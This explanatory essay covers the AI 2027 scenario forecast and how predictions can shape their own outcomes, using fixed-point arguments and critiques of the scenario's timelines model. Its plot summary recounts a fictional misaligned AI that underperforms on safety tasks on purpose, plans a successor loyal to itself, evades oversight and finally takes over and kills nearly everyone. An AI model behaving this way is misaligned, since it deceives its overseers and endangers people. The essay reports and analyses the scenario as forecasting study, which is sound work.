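# How AI scenario forecasts such as AI 2027 can change what they predict, and how to judge them

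## What AI 2027 is and what it predicted

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop from mid-2025 to 2030. Five writers (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) published it on 3 April 2025. It starts with clumsy software assistants that order takeaway food and has two endings, in one of which nearly everybody on Earth dies. The writers present it as their best guess about what the arrival of superhuman AI would look like. That makes it a scenario forecast: a dated, detailed story of one possible future, offered as a guess about what will happen. Unlike novelists, they expect readers to check the story against later events.

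### The authors and their method

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, produced AI 2027 as its first major release. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024. He is known as a forecaster mostly for *What 2026 Looks Like*, an August 2021 blog post in which he guessed at the next five years of AI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say he foresaw models that reason in written steps, sweeping US controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, but got many other things wrong. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, a blogger who joined the new project as a volunteer, lists some of these errors. For example, Kokotajlo expected the export controls in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He also expected a wave of AI-written propaganda that Alexander thinks never arrived.

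The other three authors are Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at the think tank RAND; Thomas Larsen, who founded an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialises in AI chips. Lifland described how they divided the work in an August 2026 episode of the AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He wrote most of a first draft in early 2024, and Larsen joined around the middle of that year. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision, Dean forecast computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, which Lifland thinks contributed a lot to the scenario's success.

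Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 in chronological order. They drafted the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, drafted that, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. They say they were not aiming at any particular ending the first time through, and they added the second, more hopeful one afterwards.

Some of the dates come from extending trends. Manuel, who reposted much of the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum with Kokotajlo's permission, reproduces the calculation for the most important one, the month in which AI takes over coding. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had measured the length of coding task that the best systems could complete, counted in the time a person would need. That length had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about every four months from 2024 onwards. AI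 2027 starts at 30 minutes in April 2025 and assumes that full automation of coding requires a length a little above one year, which is about twelve doublings away if a working year is 2,000 hours. If each doubling took four months, as in the recent measured trend, twelve would take four years and coding would be automated around 2029. AI 2027 instead assumes that each doubling after the first takes 15% less time than the one before, which shortens the total to about 23 months and gives a date in early 2027. The year in the title therefore depends heavily on the assumption that progress accelerates.

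AI 2027 had no trend to extrapolate for its political predictions, so it relied on wargames. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour tabletop exercise for 8 to 14 players. The exercise begins in the scenario's April 2027 because the project regards that as the last point in the story that comes anywhere near a robust prediction. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have played it, as have congressional staff and journalists, so some of the people whose conduct AI 2027 predicts have acted out versions of the scenario. The project's pages differ on whether it ran about 25 exercises or more than 30, and on whether more than 100 people or "hundreds" commented on drafts.

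The story did not always change when the forecasts did. Lifland told AXRP that the estimates of computing power went more or less directly into the text, but that he wrote up the timing forecasts fairly late, mainly to explain the team's reasoning. Moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. By publication, 2027 was the authors' most likely year, but their median dates were later.

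### The plot

The story opens with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer as well as answering questions. Companies advertise them as personal assistants, but the agents fail at much of what people ask them to do. Specialised coding agents do better and begin to change how programmers work. By late 2025 OpenBrain, a company Kokotajlo and colleagues invented to avoid singling out a real one, is building the world's largest datacentres. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for an AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

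OpenBrain bets on using AI systems to automate AI research, from writing the code to choosing and running the experiments. If this works, each model helps build a better one, which then helps more. AI 2027 tracks the effect with a multiplier on the speed of algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods as opposed to more hardware. OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 with a model called Agent-1, so a week of research with Agent-1's help yields as much as a week and a half without it. Better methods account for only about half of AI progress, and hardware keeps growing at its ordinary rate, so even a multiplier of ten makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

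In mid-2026 the Chinese government commits to the AI race. China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power, and its leading company, DeepCent, which is also fictional, is about six months behind OpenBrain. The government begins to merge the country's AI research around DeepCent and sends most new chips to one giant site beside a nuclear power station. Meanwhile, in America, a cheap version of Agent-1 disrupts the job market for junior programmers, the stock market rises 30% over the year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

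Up to this point, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends. It warns that its forecast becomes much more uncertain after 2026, when AI progress starts to speed up further AI research, and it treats as plausible that the events of 2027 could unfold up to about five times slower or faster. As of October 2026, the period covered by the better-grounded part of the forecast is nearly over.

AI 2027 predicted four milestones in AI progress through 2027. The definitions and months below come from the text that Manuel reposted, and the multipliers come from AI Futures Project's *Summary*.

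| Milestone | Meaning | Month (race ending) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best human coder's job on AI research tasks, faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies | March 2027 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same, for all the cognitive work in AI research | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
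| Artificial superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 |

In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that the model might be able to survive and copy itself on outside servers if it ever escaped and wanted to. The company keeps the model in-house, but in February China steals its weights, the file of learned numbers needed to run it. AI 2027 describes the theft in some detail: the thieves use an insider's credentials to take a 4% fragment of the file from each of 25 servers, and they have the whole file in under two hours. The US retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little damage. From then on, the fear of losing a lead of a few months influences almost every decision in the story.

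Agent-3 follows in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Research speeds up only fourfold, because bottlenecks remain and extra coding labour brings diminishing returns. Earlier models reasoned in English, but Agent-3 does some of its reasoning in strings of numbers that people cannot read. In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a smaller version of Agent-3 to the public.

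By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. With 300,000 copies running, the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain tried to train into it. The training rewarded success at difficult tasks and, outside a narrow range of checkable questions, could not distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. As a result, Agent-4 pursues success and faster AI research, and treats the company's rules as a nuisance. It plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4. Researchers catch it, partly because its performance on some safety tasks improves when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been trying to do badly.

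Somebody leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times in October, causing a public outcry. The government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee to decide whether the company may keep using Agent-4. The evidence against the model is worrying but inconclusive, and DeepCent is two months behind. The story splits depending on what the committee decides.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which within months is advising most senior US officials. During 2028, America and China both let their AIs direct a huge build-up of robot factories and weapons. In 2029, the two countries make peace and agree to replace both AIs with a single jointly designed one. The deal is a sham because both old AIs were misaligned and the new one inherits their aims. In mid-2030,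 the new AI releases biological weapons, and almost nobody survives.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in outside safety researchers, and questions isolated copies until they contradict one another. It then shuts Agent-4 down and switches to models that reason in readable English. Progress slows because the first of these models, Safer-1, makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. To protect the lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, and OpenBrain ends up with half of the world's AI computing power. It eventually builds a superintelligence that does what the committee wants. China's AI, still misaligned but weaker, agrees to cooperate in return for a share of the resources of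 deep space. A small group of executives and officials now has power over everyone else, and in the scenario it happens to use that power largely well.

Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried for some time to write a more robust good ending, in which people had more than a few months to make AI safe. They could not find geopolitical assumptions for it that seemed realistic, so the version they published depends on luck at several points. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident in it than they were.

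### Stated aims and reach

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their goal in AI 2027 is to predict accurately, not to recommend a course of events (the group's later AI 2040 is a different kind of work). In *Footnotes*, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope that the forecast will be self-fulfilling, coming true because people read it and act on it. They deny doing this and write, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!"

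Besides accuracy, the authors wanted to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards good futures. They offered $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario and $100 for any error a reader found. Lifland has said that a story reaches a wide audience and feels more pressing than an abstract argument. Alexander hoped that readers would come to find superhuman AI within three to five years plausible, or would at least argue about specifics. These aims are not dishonest, but they conflict with accuracy, because if enough people take the race ending seriously and prevent it, the forecast fails even though the authors get the outcome they wanted. The denial in the footnote also covers only intentions, and an investor can still act on the predicted date while ignoring the warning.

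A few weeks after the launch, the AI Futures Project reported in a round-up of media and criticism that almost a million people had visited the *AI 2027* site and 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. These are the project's own early figures, and they don't show how many visitors read the whole scenario. Kokotajlo also appeared on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* and on the broadcaster Glenn Beck's show, and he and Lifland spoke to Lawfare, a national-security publication. Team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said that he had read the scenario. A few readers in positions like his may matter more to its influence than the million visits.

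Did publishing AI 2027 change the chances of the events in it, whether by drawing money into AI, influencing officials and developers, or frightening people into caution? If so, how should people judge the forecast? Kokotajlo and colleagues made their predictions concrete so that people could work out years later who had been right, which is harder if the forecast helped to decide the result.

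## How a prediction can change its own outcome

A forecast about people can change its own outcome because people can hear it and react. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) contrasted Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever anyone predicts, with an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is flourishing and has plenty of assets it could turn into cash, but a false rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Some depositors queue to take their money out, and others see the queue and join it. No bank holds enough cash to repay everyone at once, so by the end of the next day the bank really is insolvent.

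Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. He also worried that the outcome would then seem to confirm the original belief. If a false rumour that a bank is insolvent causes a run that closes it, whoever started the rumour can point to the closure as proof of having been right. He called this a "reign of error". One of his shorter examples is close to the arms race in AI 2027. Two governments believe that war between them is inevitable. Each sees the other's preparations as offensive and its own as defensive, and the stockpiles they build help to bring the war about. Merton also mentioned the reverse in a footnote, a "suicidal prophecy" that changes people's behaviour so much that it fails, but he did not pursue the idea.

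The philosopher Karl Popper later called this kind of influence the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek story, a prophecy that Oedipus would kill his father led the father to abandon him as a baby, which is why Oedipus did not recognise the man he later killed. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) lists Popper's term as another name for Merton's, although Popper used it both for predictions that help cause an event and for those that help prevent it. Computer scientists now call a forecast "performative" if publishing it changes the chance of the event it predicts. Such a forecast is self-fulfilling if the event happens because people acted on the forecast, and self-defeating if their actions prevent the event.

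Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the outset. This makes it hard to apply to AI 2027, because nobody could have known in April 2025 whether "superhuman coders in March 2027" was false. Biggs avoids the problem by asking whether a different belief would have produced a different reality. He also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think their belief simply reflected the facts. That would exclude an investor who funds AI companies because he expects everyone else to, and who knows that this is why the companies will grow. The requirement makes sense for a sociologist studying delusions, but it seems unnecessary for judging a forecast, where what matters is whether the forecast had an effect.

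There is less evidence that beliefs often fulfil themselves than Merton's parable suggests. Biggs reviewed studies of American bank runs from before the federal government insured deposits. Runs forced some sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but he found little evidence that they often made solvent banks fail. In the Chicago panic of 1932, where Merton set his parable, the banks that failed already differed in their finances from those that survived. Large depositors knew more about those finances and kept their confidence in the sound banks.

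Biggs also describes an online experiment in which researchers inverted the popularity rankings of songs, so that the most downloaded song appeared as the least downloaded. The worst songs gained listeners and the best ones lost them, but over time the very best songs climbed back up. Biggs notes that people often act on wrong beliefs but only rarely make them true by doing so.

### Whether a correct public forecast can exist

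Suppose a forecaster tries to allow for how people will react to her forecast. She expects a 30% chance of a bank run, works out that announcing this would raise the chance to 45%, and changes her forecast to 45%. But announcing 45% would raise the chance again, so she has to revise again, and so on. *Reflexive Prediction*, by the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, describes this infinite regress as the original reason for thinking that correct public predictions in the social sciences might be impossible. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern had drawn roughly that conclusion in 1928.

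In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper by Herbert Simon on election predictions showed that the regress does not always prevent a prediction from being correct. Their argument is easiest to follow for a single event that either happens or does not.

Write p for the chance that the forecaster publishes, and r(p) for the real chance of the event once people have reacted to p. The rule r is the response function. If nobody reacts, r(p) is the same number for every p. A forecast is correct when the published chance equals the real one, that is, when p = r(p), and a value of p with this property is a fixed point. (A correct forecast of 20% can still precede the event. It is correct if the event really did have one chance in five.)

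If r is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, then it has at least one fixed point between 0 and 1. The gap r(p) − p cannot be negative when p is 0, because no real chance is below 0, and it cannot be positive when p is 1, because no real chance is above 1. Since the gap never jumps, it must equal zero for some p in this range, and that p is a fixed point. Fixed-point theorems from topology, used in the 1954 work, extend the result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

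The argument works for warnings too. Suppose r(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, so the more alarming the forecast, the more people do to prevent the event. A forecaster who publishes 0.9 brings the real chance down to 0.45 and is badly wrong. If she publishes 0.6, the real chance is also 0.6, because she has allowed for the precautions her warning will cause. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, says that at least one correct prediction exists, conceptually, in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves.

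Perdomo points out that Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved that correct forecasts exist without showing how to find them. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued their work with a fuller model of an economy. He found that unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

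Continuity is also an assumption about how people react, and it is more plausible for crowds than for committees. If a million depositors would each withdraw their money at a different level of alarm, raising the published chance by one point leads a few more of them to withdraw, and r changes smoothly. But r can jump if the event depends on a handful of officials who act once a forecast passes some level, and the outcome in AI 2027 depends on a 6–4 committee vote.

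### Three response functions

The numbers in the following examples are invented. In the first column of results, people respond gradually, with r(p) = 0.10 + 0.5p. In the other two, they respond only when the published chance reaches 0.5. Their response raises the event's chance from 0.1 to 0.7 in the "bandwagon" case and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2 in the "alarm" case. Bold marks the correct forecasts.

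| Published chance | Real chance, gradual response | Real chance, bandwagon threshold | Real chance, alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | **0.10** | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | **0.20** | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | **0.70** | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

If the response is gradual, so that publishing a forecast of p makes the real chance 0.10 + 0.5p, the only correct forecast is 0.20. A forecaster who publishes 0.60 raises the real chance to 0.40. That is twice what it would be if she had published 0.20, but her forecast is still 20 percentage points too high. Influence is therefore different from self-fulfilment, since a forecast can make what it predicts more likely and still be wrong.

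This example also shows how the infinite regress can end. If the forecaster starts at 0.60 and keeps revising to match the reaction, her reports run 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.25, 0.225 and so on. Each revision halves the distance to 0.20. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show more generally, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, that there is exactly one fixed point if the real chance always moves by less than some fixed fraction (below one) of any change in the published chance.

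Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied the same process in machine learning, where a company makes many predictions and can learn from the results. In their example, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. The bank then retrains the model on data that its own predictions helped to create, which is one step of the revision above. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data its use produces would leave it unchanged. They proved that repeated retraining settles on such a model if people's behaviour is not too sensitive to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions. Stable models do not always make the smallest errors, because a different model might push people into behaviour that is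 easier to predict. This is one reason ordinary scoring rules go wrong for performative forecasts.

Their framework assumes that using the same model twice produces the same reaction, so r does not change while the company learns about it. That assumption doesn't hold for AI 2027, which came out once, into a political situation that has kept changing. Nobody has measured its response function.

**Bandwagon threshold.** Suppose investors will build a large datacentre only if a respected forecaster puts the chance of some AI milestone at 0.5 or more. The chance is 0.1 without the datacentre and 0.7 with it. The forecaster would be correct whether she published 0.1 or 0.7, but the milestone is seven times as likely if she publishes 0.7, so the choice is serious if the milestone is dangerous. Because both forecasts would be accurate, she has to choose between them on some other ground, such as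 which outcome would be better for people.

No one could tell from her track record that she had made a choice. If she made many such forecasts, all at 0.7, and the event followed 70% of the time, someone who looked only at the data could conclude, as Perdomo observes, that she was merely very good at predicting and had no effect on events.

Several correct forecasts can also exist when the response has no jumps. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts a bank run. Their response function has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The middle one is unstable, because publishing 0.5 makes the real chance of a run about 0.48, and publishing 0.7 makes it about 0.72. A newspaper that kept revising its forecast to match its readers' reaction would move away from 0.6 and end up near 0.1 or 0.9, depending on where it started.

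**Alarm threshold.** Suppose the event is a disaster that has a 0.8 chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 0.2 chance if it acts. The government will act only if the published chance is at least 0.5. Publishing 0.5 or more therefore lowers the real chance to 0.2, while publishing anything less leaves it at 0.8, so no published forecast can be correct. A forecaster who kept revising her forecast to match the resulting chance would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. Perdomo and colleagues use a more extreme version, in which the outcome is certain to go against the prediction, to show that stable models need not exist.

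*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the same problem with Covid-19. A forecast of many cases leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases, while a forecast of few cases leads them to relax. The paper proposes making the forecast conditional on the policy, so that it predicts many cases without distancing and few with it. Both predictions can be correct whatever the government decides. This works if the forecast affects the number of cases only through the decision about distancing, and if nothing else influences both the decision and the cases. Some Covid forecasters used a simpler remedy and predicted only a short way ahead, before any new policy could have much effect, but a five-year scenario cannot do that. AI 2027's two endings resemble a pair of conditional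 forecasts, since each describes what follows from one result of the committee's vote. If a reader helped change such a vote in real life, that would not show that either ending was wrong.

Perdomo offers a stranger solution, which is to randomise. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between publishing 0.49 and 0.50. The event follows 80% of her reports of 0.49 and 20% of her reports of 0.50, so over many occasions it happens about half the time. Anyone who reads both numbers as "about a half" will find that her forecasts match how often the event happens. But the forecasts are useless, because she always gives practically the same number and nobody can tell from it when the event is coming. Perdomo shows more generally that forecasts can pass demanding tests of this sort while explaining none of the variation in what happens.

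### What self-fulfilment needs

For a forecast to bring about the event it predicts, four things have to be true:

1. The forecast reaches people who can affect the event.
2. They believe it.
3. They respond in the direction that the forecast points.
4. Their response is strong enough to produce the event.

A self-defeating forecast needs the same things, except that people respond in the opposite direction.

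Every depositor in Merton's parable could weaken the bank by withdrawing money, so a rumour made the bank fail once it reached enough of them. Far fewer people can affect the development of AI, mainly those who control budgets, laws or research programmes.

People may act on a prediction even if they think it is probably false. Biggs notes that a depositor who doubts the rumour about his bank may still be sensible to withdraw his money, because he loses little by withdrawing it and could lose his savings by leaving it there. Similarly, an official might give AI 2027 a 10% chance of being roughly right and still decide to prepare for it. So the scenario could affect officials even if a survey found that most of them doubt it.

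The hardest thing to predict is whether a forecast will speed AI up or slow it down. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that optimistic forecasts may speed AI up by attracting funding and talent and by making regulation seem urgent, while pessimistic forecasts may slow it down by reducing investment or making people complacent. Regulation seems out of place among the things that speed AI up, since a government that regulates urgently might well slow development. The distinction is also hard to apply to AI 2027, which is optimistic about how fast AI will progress but pessimistic about how it will end, and so could move readers either way. The report supports its account with the history of Moore's law in the chip industry, but does not measure any such effect for AI.

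Even when people's response to a prediction pushes the outcome toward it, the effect can be too weak to make the prediction come true. Biggs describes experiments in which researchers falsely told teachers that some pupils, chosen at random, had exceptional potential. Under the most favourable conditions, 63% of those pupils later scored above the comparison group's median in IQ tests, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect. The teachers' belief made a difference, but not enough to make average pupils exceptional.

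Financial models provide a stronger case. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises a scale devised by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie: people may merely use a model, the model may change what they do, or it may make the world resemble the model. The forecaster who published 0.60 and raised the chance to 0.40 changed what people did, but the world did not come to match her forecast. A well-known formula for pricing stock options reached the third level for a time. Biggs recounts that traders used the formula to decide what to buy, helped by data sheets that one of its inventors sold, and market prices came to match it closely. In the crash of 1987, traders found that the formula underestimated how much stock prices could swing.

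### Testing whether the forecast made the difference

A forecast influenced an event if the event would have been less likely, or would have happened later, had nobody published the forecast. Historical evidence can sometimes show whether a belief had this kind of influence, as in Merton's main example. White trade unionists in America kept black workers out of their unions on the grounds that black workers were strikebreakers. Merton argued that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, because it left those workers with few other jobs. His evidence was that black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where the unions had begun to admit black members.

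The test compares the response function r(p) with the chance of the event when no forecast is published. That baseline is not r(0), because publishing a forecast of "no chance" may make people careless. Suppose the baseline is 0.10, and publishing a forecast of 0.60 raises the chance to 0.40. If the event then happens, the forecaster will seem to have been right, but the event alone does not show whether the forecast caused it. Even though the forecast quadrupled the chance, the event would have happened anyway in one out of four of the cases where it happens (0.10 divided by 0.40, assuming the forecast never prevents it).

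For AI 2027, the baseline must also include similar predictions by others. Sarma and colleagues mention that some leaders of the top AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. Those predictions would have existed without AI 2027, so its effect is only what it added to them. This effect is difficult to measure, and the methods are imperfect.

The test includes the words "or later" because a forecast can hasten an event that would have happened anyway. Suppose that without AI 2027 the first superhuman coder would arrive in 2031, and that investors excited by the forecast bring it forward to 2029. The chance that it arrives eventually has not changed, but the chance that it arrives before 2030 has gone from zero to one. A forecast of 2029 would have fulfilled itself, while a forecast of 2027 would have moved the date by two years and still been wrong. Causing an event that would otherwise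 never have happened is a much larger effect and would need stronger evidence. Hastening an event can still do harm. In AI 2027, a margin of two months is a factor in the committee's vote, so losing two years of preparation would be serious.

A prediction's effect on its own outcome also depends on whether it concerns capability, meaning what AI systems will be able to do, or conduct, meaning what people will choose to do. The superhuman coder of March 2027 is a forecast of capability, while China's theft of OpenBrain's model and the committee's vote to carry on are forecasts of conduct. Readers can affect capability only indirectly, by supplying money, chips and researchers. These take time to have an effect and may run into technical limits, so the response is probably gradual and fairly weak. Conduct can respond much faster and more abruptly, because the people in the forecast can read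 it and then decide whether to do what it predicts.

Some predictions have elements of both. Sarma and colleagues distinguish a technical capability from its deployment and from the transformation of society, and a company might have a model that can do a job long before it lets the model do it. A forecast can even make the same act more likely in one way and less likely in another. AI 2027's account of the theft can help a security team guard against the method, but it can also lead a spy to try it.

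## How a scenario differs from a probability forecast, and why it convinces

Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster gives a superhuman coder a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. This is a probability forecast, a stated chance of an event she has defined in advance. If the coder arrives by then, she was not necessarily wrong. To judge her probabilities, people need many of her forecasts, so they can check whether about a fifth of the events she put at 20% happened. A single outcome is strong evidence against her only if she gave it a chance close to zero.

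AI 2027 makes many more claims than a probability forecast, but it is harder to say what would count against it. The story gives the month when OpenBrain's model is stolen and the committee's vote count, though nobody on the team expected all of this to happen. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write the outcomes they thought most likely on big questions such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. So governments ignoring superhuman AI altogether would count against the scenario, while a theft in June instead of February would matter little. This is a reasonable way to read the scenario, but the story presents both kinds of claim in the same confident tone, so it is easy to credit a correct prediction as foresight and dismiss a wrong one as an incidental detail.

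The detail does let people check a scenario early. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but criticizes the prediction for being imprecise and having no intermediate predictions. AI 2027 has dozens of them, so Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, could estimate after less than a year that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%.

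### The arithmetic of a long story

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If each step has an 80% chance, the whole story has about an 11% chance. A reader who finds every step convincing can easily believe the whole story, even though it probably won't happen.

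A scenario can be the most likely story available and still probably be wrong. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of coming true. A story that departs from it at one step and takes the 80% branch at the other nine has at most a 2.7% chance, so the first is at least four times as likely.

A single step in AI 2027 makes the full story improbable. The authors had to give the misaligned AI particular goals, and they chose aims that are useful for almost any purpose, which the AI comes to value for their own sake. Lifland recalled on AXRP that they gave this a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. The whole story cannot be more likely than that, however likely the other steps are.

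This arithmetic is also easy to misuse. The chance of each step must assume that the earlier steps have happened, because the steps in AI 2027 depend heavily on one another. If AI can do all of a company's coding by March 2027, it is much more likely to be able to do all of the company's research by the end of the year. A sceptic who multiplies the chances as if the steps were unrelated will get a figure that is far too low. Many steps are also unnecessary to the conclusion. The race could go on even if China failed to steal the model, so the chance that misaligned AI takes over by some route is higher than the chance that it takes over by this one.

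Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give people something to examine and argue with, even when they are unlikely. The team tried to make the scenario as plausible as they could at the level of detail they had chosen.

They could not do this by picking the most likely event for each month. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always chose the most likely event would then produce a story in which nothing extraordinary happens. But the chance of that over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is only about 37%, so the most probable sequence is unusually calm. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more strange events, though he recognises that critics would have picked on each of them.

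### Most likely year and median year

The modal year for an event is the single most likely one, and the median year is the one by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. They differ when the possible dates are lopsided. AI cannot arrive earlier than now, but it could arrive decades after the modal year, and that possibility makes the median year later than the modal year. The chances below are invented.

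| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 16% | 21% |
| 2028 | 14% | 35% |
| 2029 | 11% | 46% |
| 2030 | 9% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | |

Here the most likely year is 2027 and the median year is 2030. Someone with these beliefs could honestly write a story set in 2027 while thinking there was an 84% chance the event would happen in another year.

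The year in AI 2027's title was earlier than its lead author's median forecast for AGI in April 2025, although the team still considered 2027 about the most likely year. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the April 2025 medians as 2028 for Kokotajlo, the lead author, and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 from late 2022 until early 2025.

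Much of the public missed the distinction. When AI Futures Project published a new model at the end of 2025, the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers compared its output with the old modal year and reported a large delay. Part of the delay was real, but part came from comparing a mode with something closer to a median. The project admits that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's opening page explaining that 2027 had been their modal year. By then the scenario had been out for more than seven months under a title that gives a date without indicating any uncertainty.

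A story written step by step is also likely to predict events too early, because each step can overrun by much more than it can finish ahead of time. If a writer adds up the most likely duration of each step, the sum will usually be shorter than the most likely duration of the whole sequence. Building projects finish late for the same reason, even when each part of the schedule looked sensible.

### The model behind the date

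AI 2027 came with a mathematical model of its timelines. In mid-2025, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym reviewed the model's code and wrote a long critique. He mainly criticized the shape of the growth curve. The model gave about 40% weight to a curve on which the length of task that AI can complete doubles at a steady rate, and about 40% to one on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

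On the second curve, if the first doubling of task length takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Task length therefore becomes infinite on a fixed date, regardless of how capable AI was at the start. One reader tested this by cutting the starting task length in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although its median moved out to 2035.

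The scenario's own calculation behaves in the same way. It starts with a doubling that takes four months in April 2025, and each later doubling takes 15% less time than the one before. The table shows how the result changes if the 15% is different, and if the tasks required are about a thousand times as long, which adds ten doublings.

| Reduction in each doubling time | Twelve doublings take | Date reached | Twenty-two doublings take |
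|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 months | April 2029 | 88 months |
| 5% | 37 months | May 2028 | 54 months |
| 10% | 29 months | September 2027 | 36 months |
| 15% | 23 months | March 2027 | 26 months |

At 15%, making the test a thousand times harder delays the superhuman coder by only three months, but changing 15% to 5% delays it by more than a year. The forecast therefore depends little on how good an AI has to be, which sounds like the most important question, and heavily on a percentage that nobody has measured. The critic also found that the original code used single fixed values for this percentage and the starting task length, so the spread of dates in the published graphs left out some of the uncertainty that mattered most.

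Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted several of the criticisms, paid the critic a $500 bounty and withdrew one of his arguments for accelerating growth, which was, if anything, evidence against it. He agreed that a graph the team had promoted on social media did not represent the model's typical output, and that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. A revised model included uncertainty about the rate of acceleration.

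He disagreed that the model was useless. He argued that some acceleration is plausible because moving from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than moving from one-day to ten-day tasks. He thought it better to estimate an important factor by judgement than to leave it out for lack of data. He also pointed out that even without built-in acceleration, the model's chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 was more than 10%. In the revised version, the median dates for superhuman coders were 2029 and 2030, and the chance of them arriving by the end of 2027 was 25% to 40%.

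The critic seems right about the mathematics, and Lifland seems right that this does not show 2027 to be impossible. Lifland also agreed that the model's many adjustable inputs are a reason to distrust it. The model shows only that a date in 2027 is consistent with assumptions that informed people find reasonable, which is weaker than deriving the date from data. Readers who took the graphs as independent support for the story were mistaken, because both rest on the authors' intuitions.

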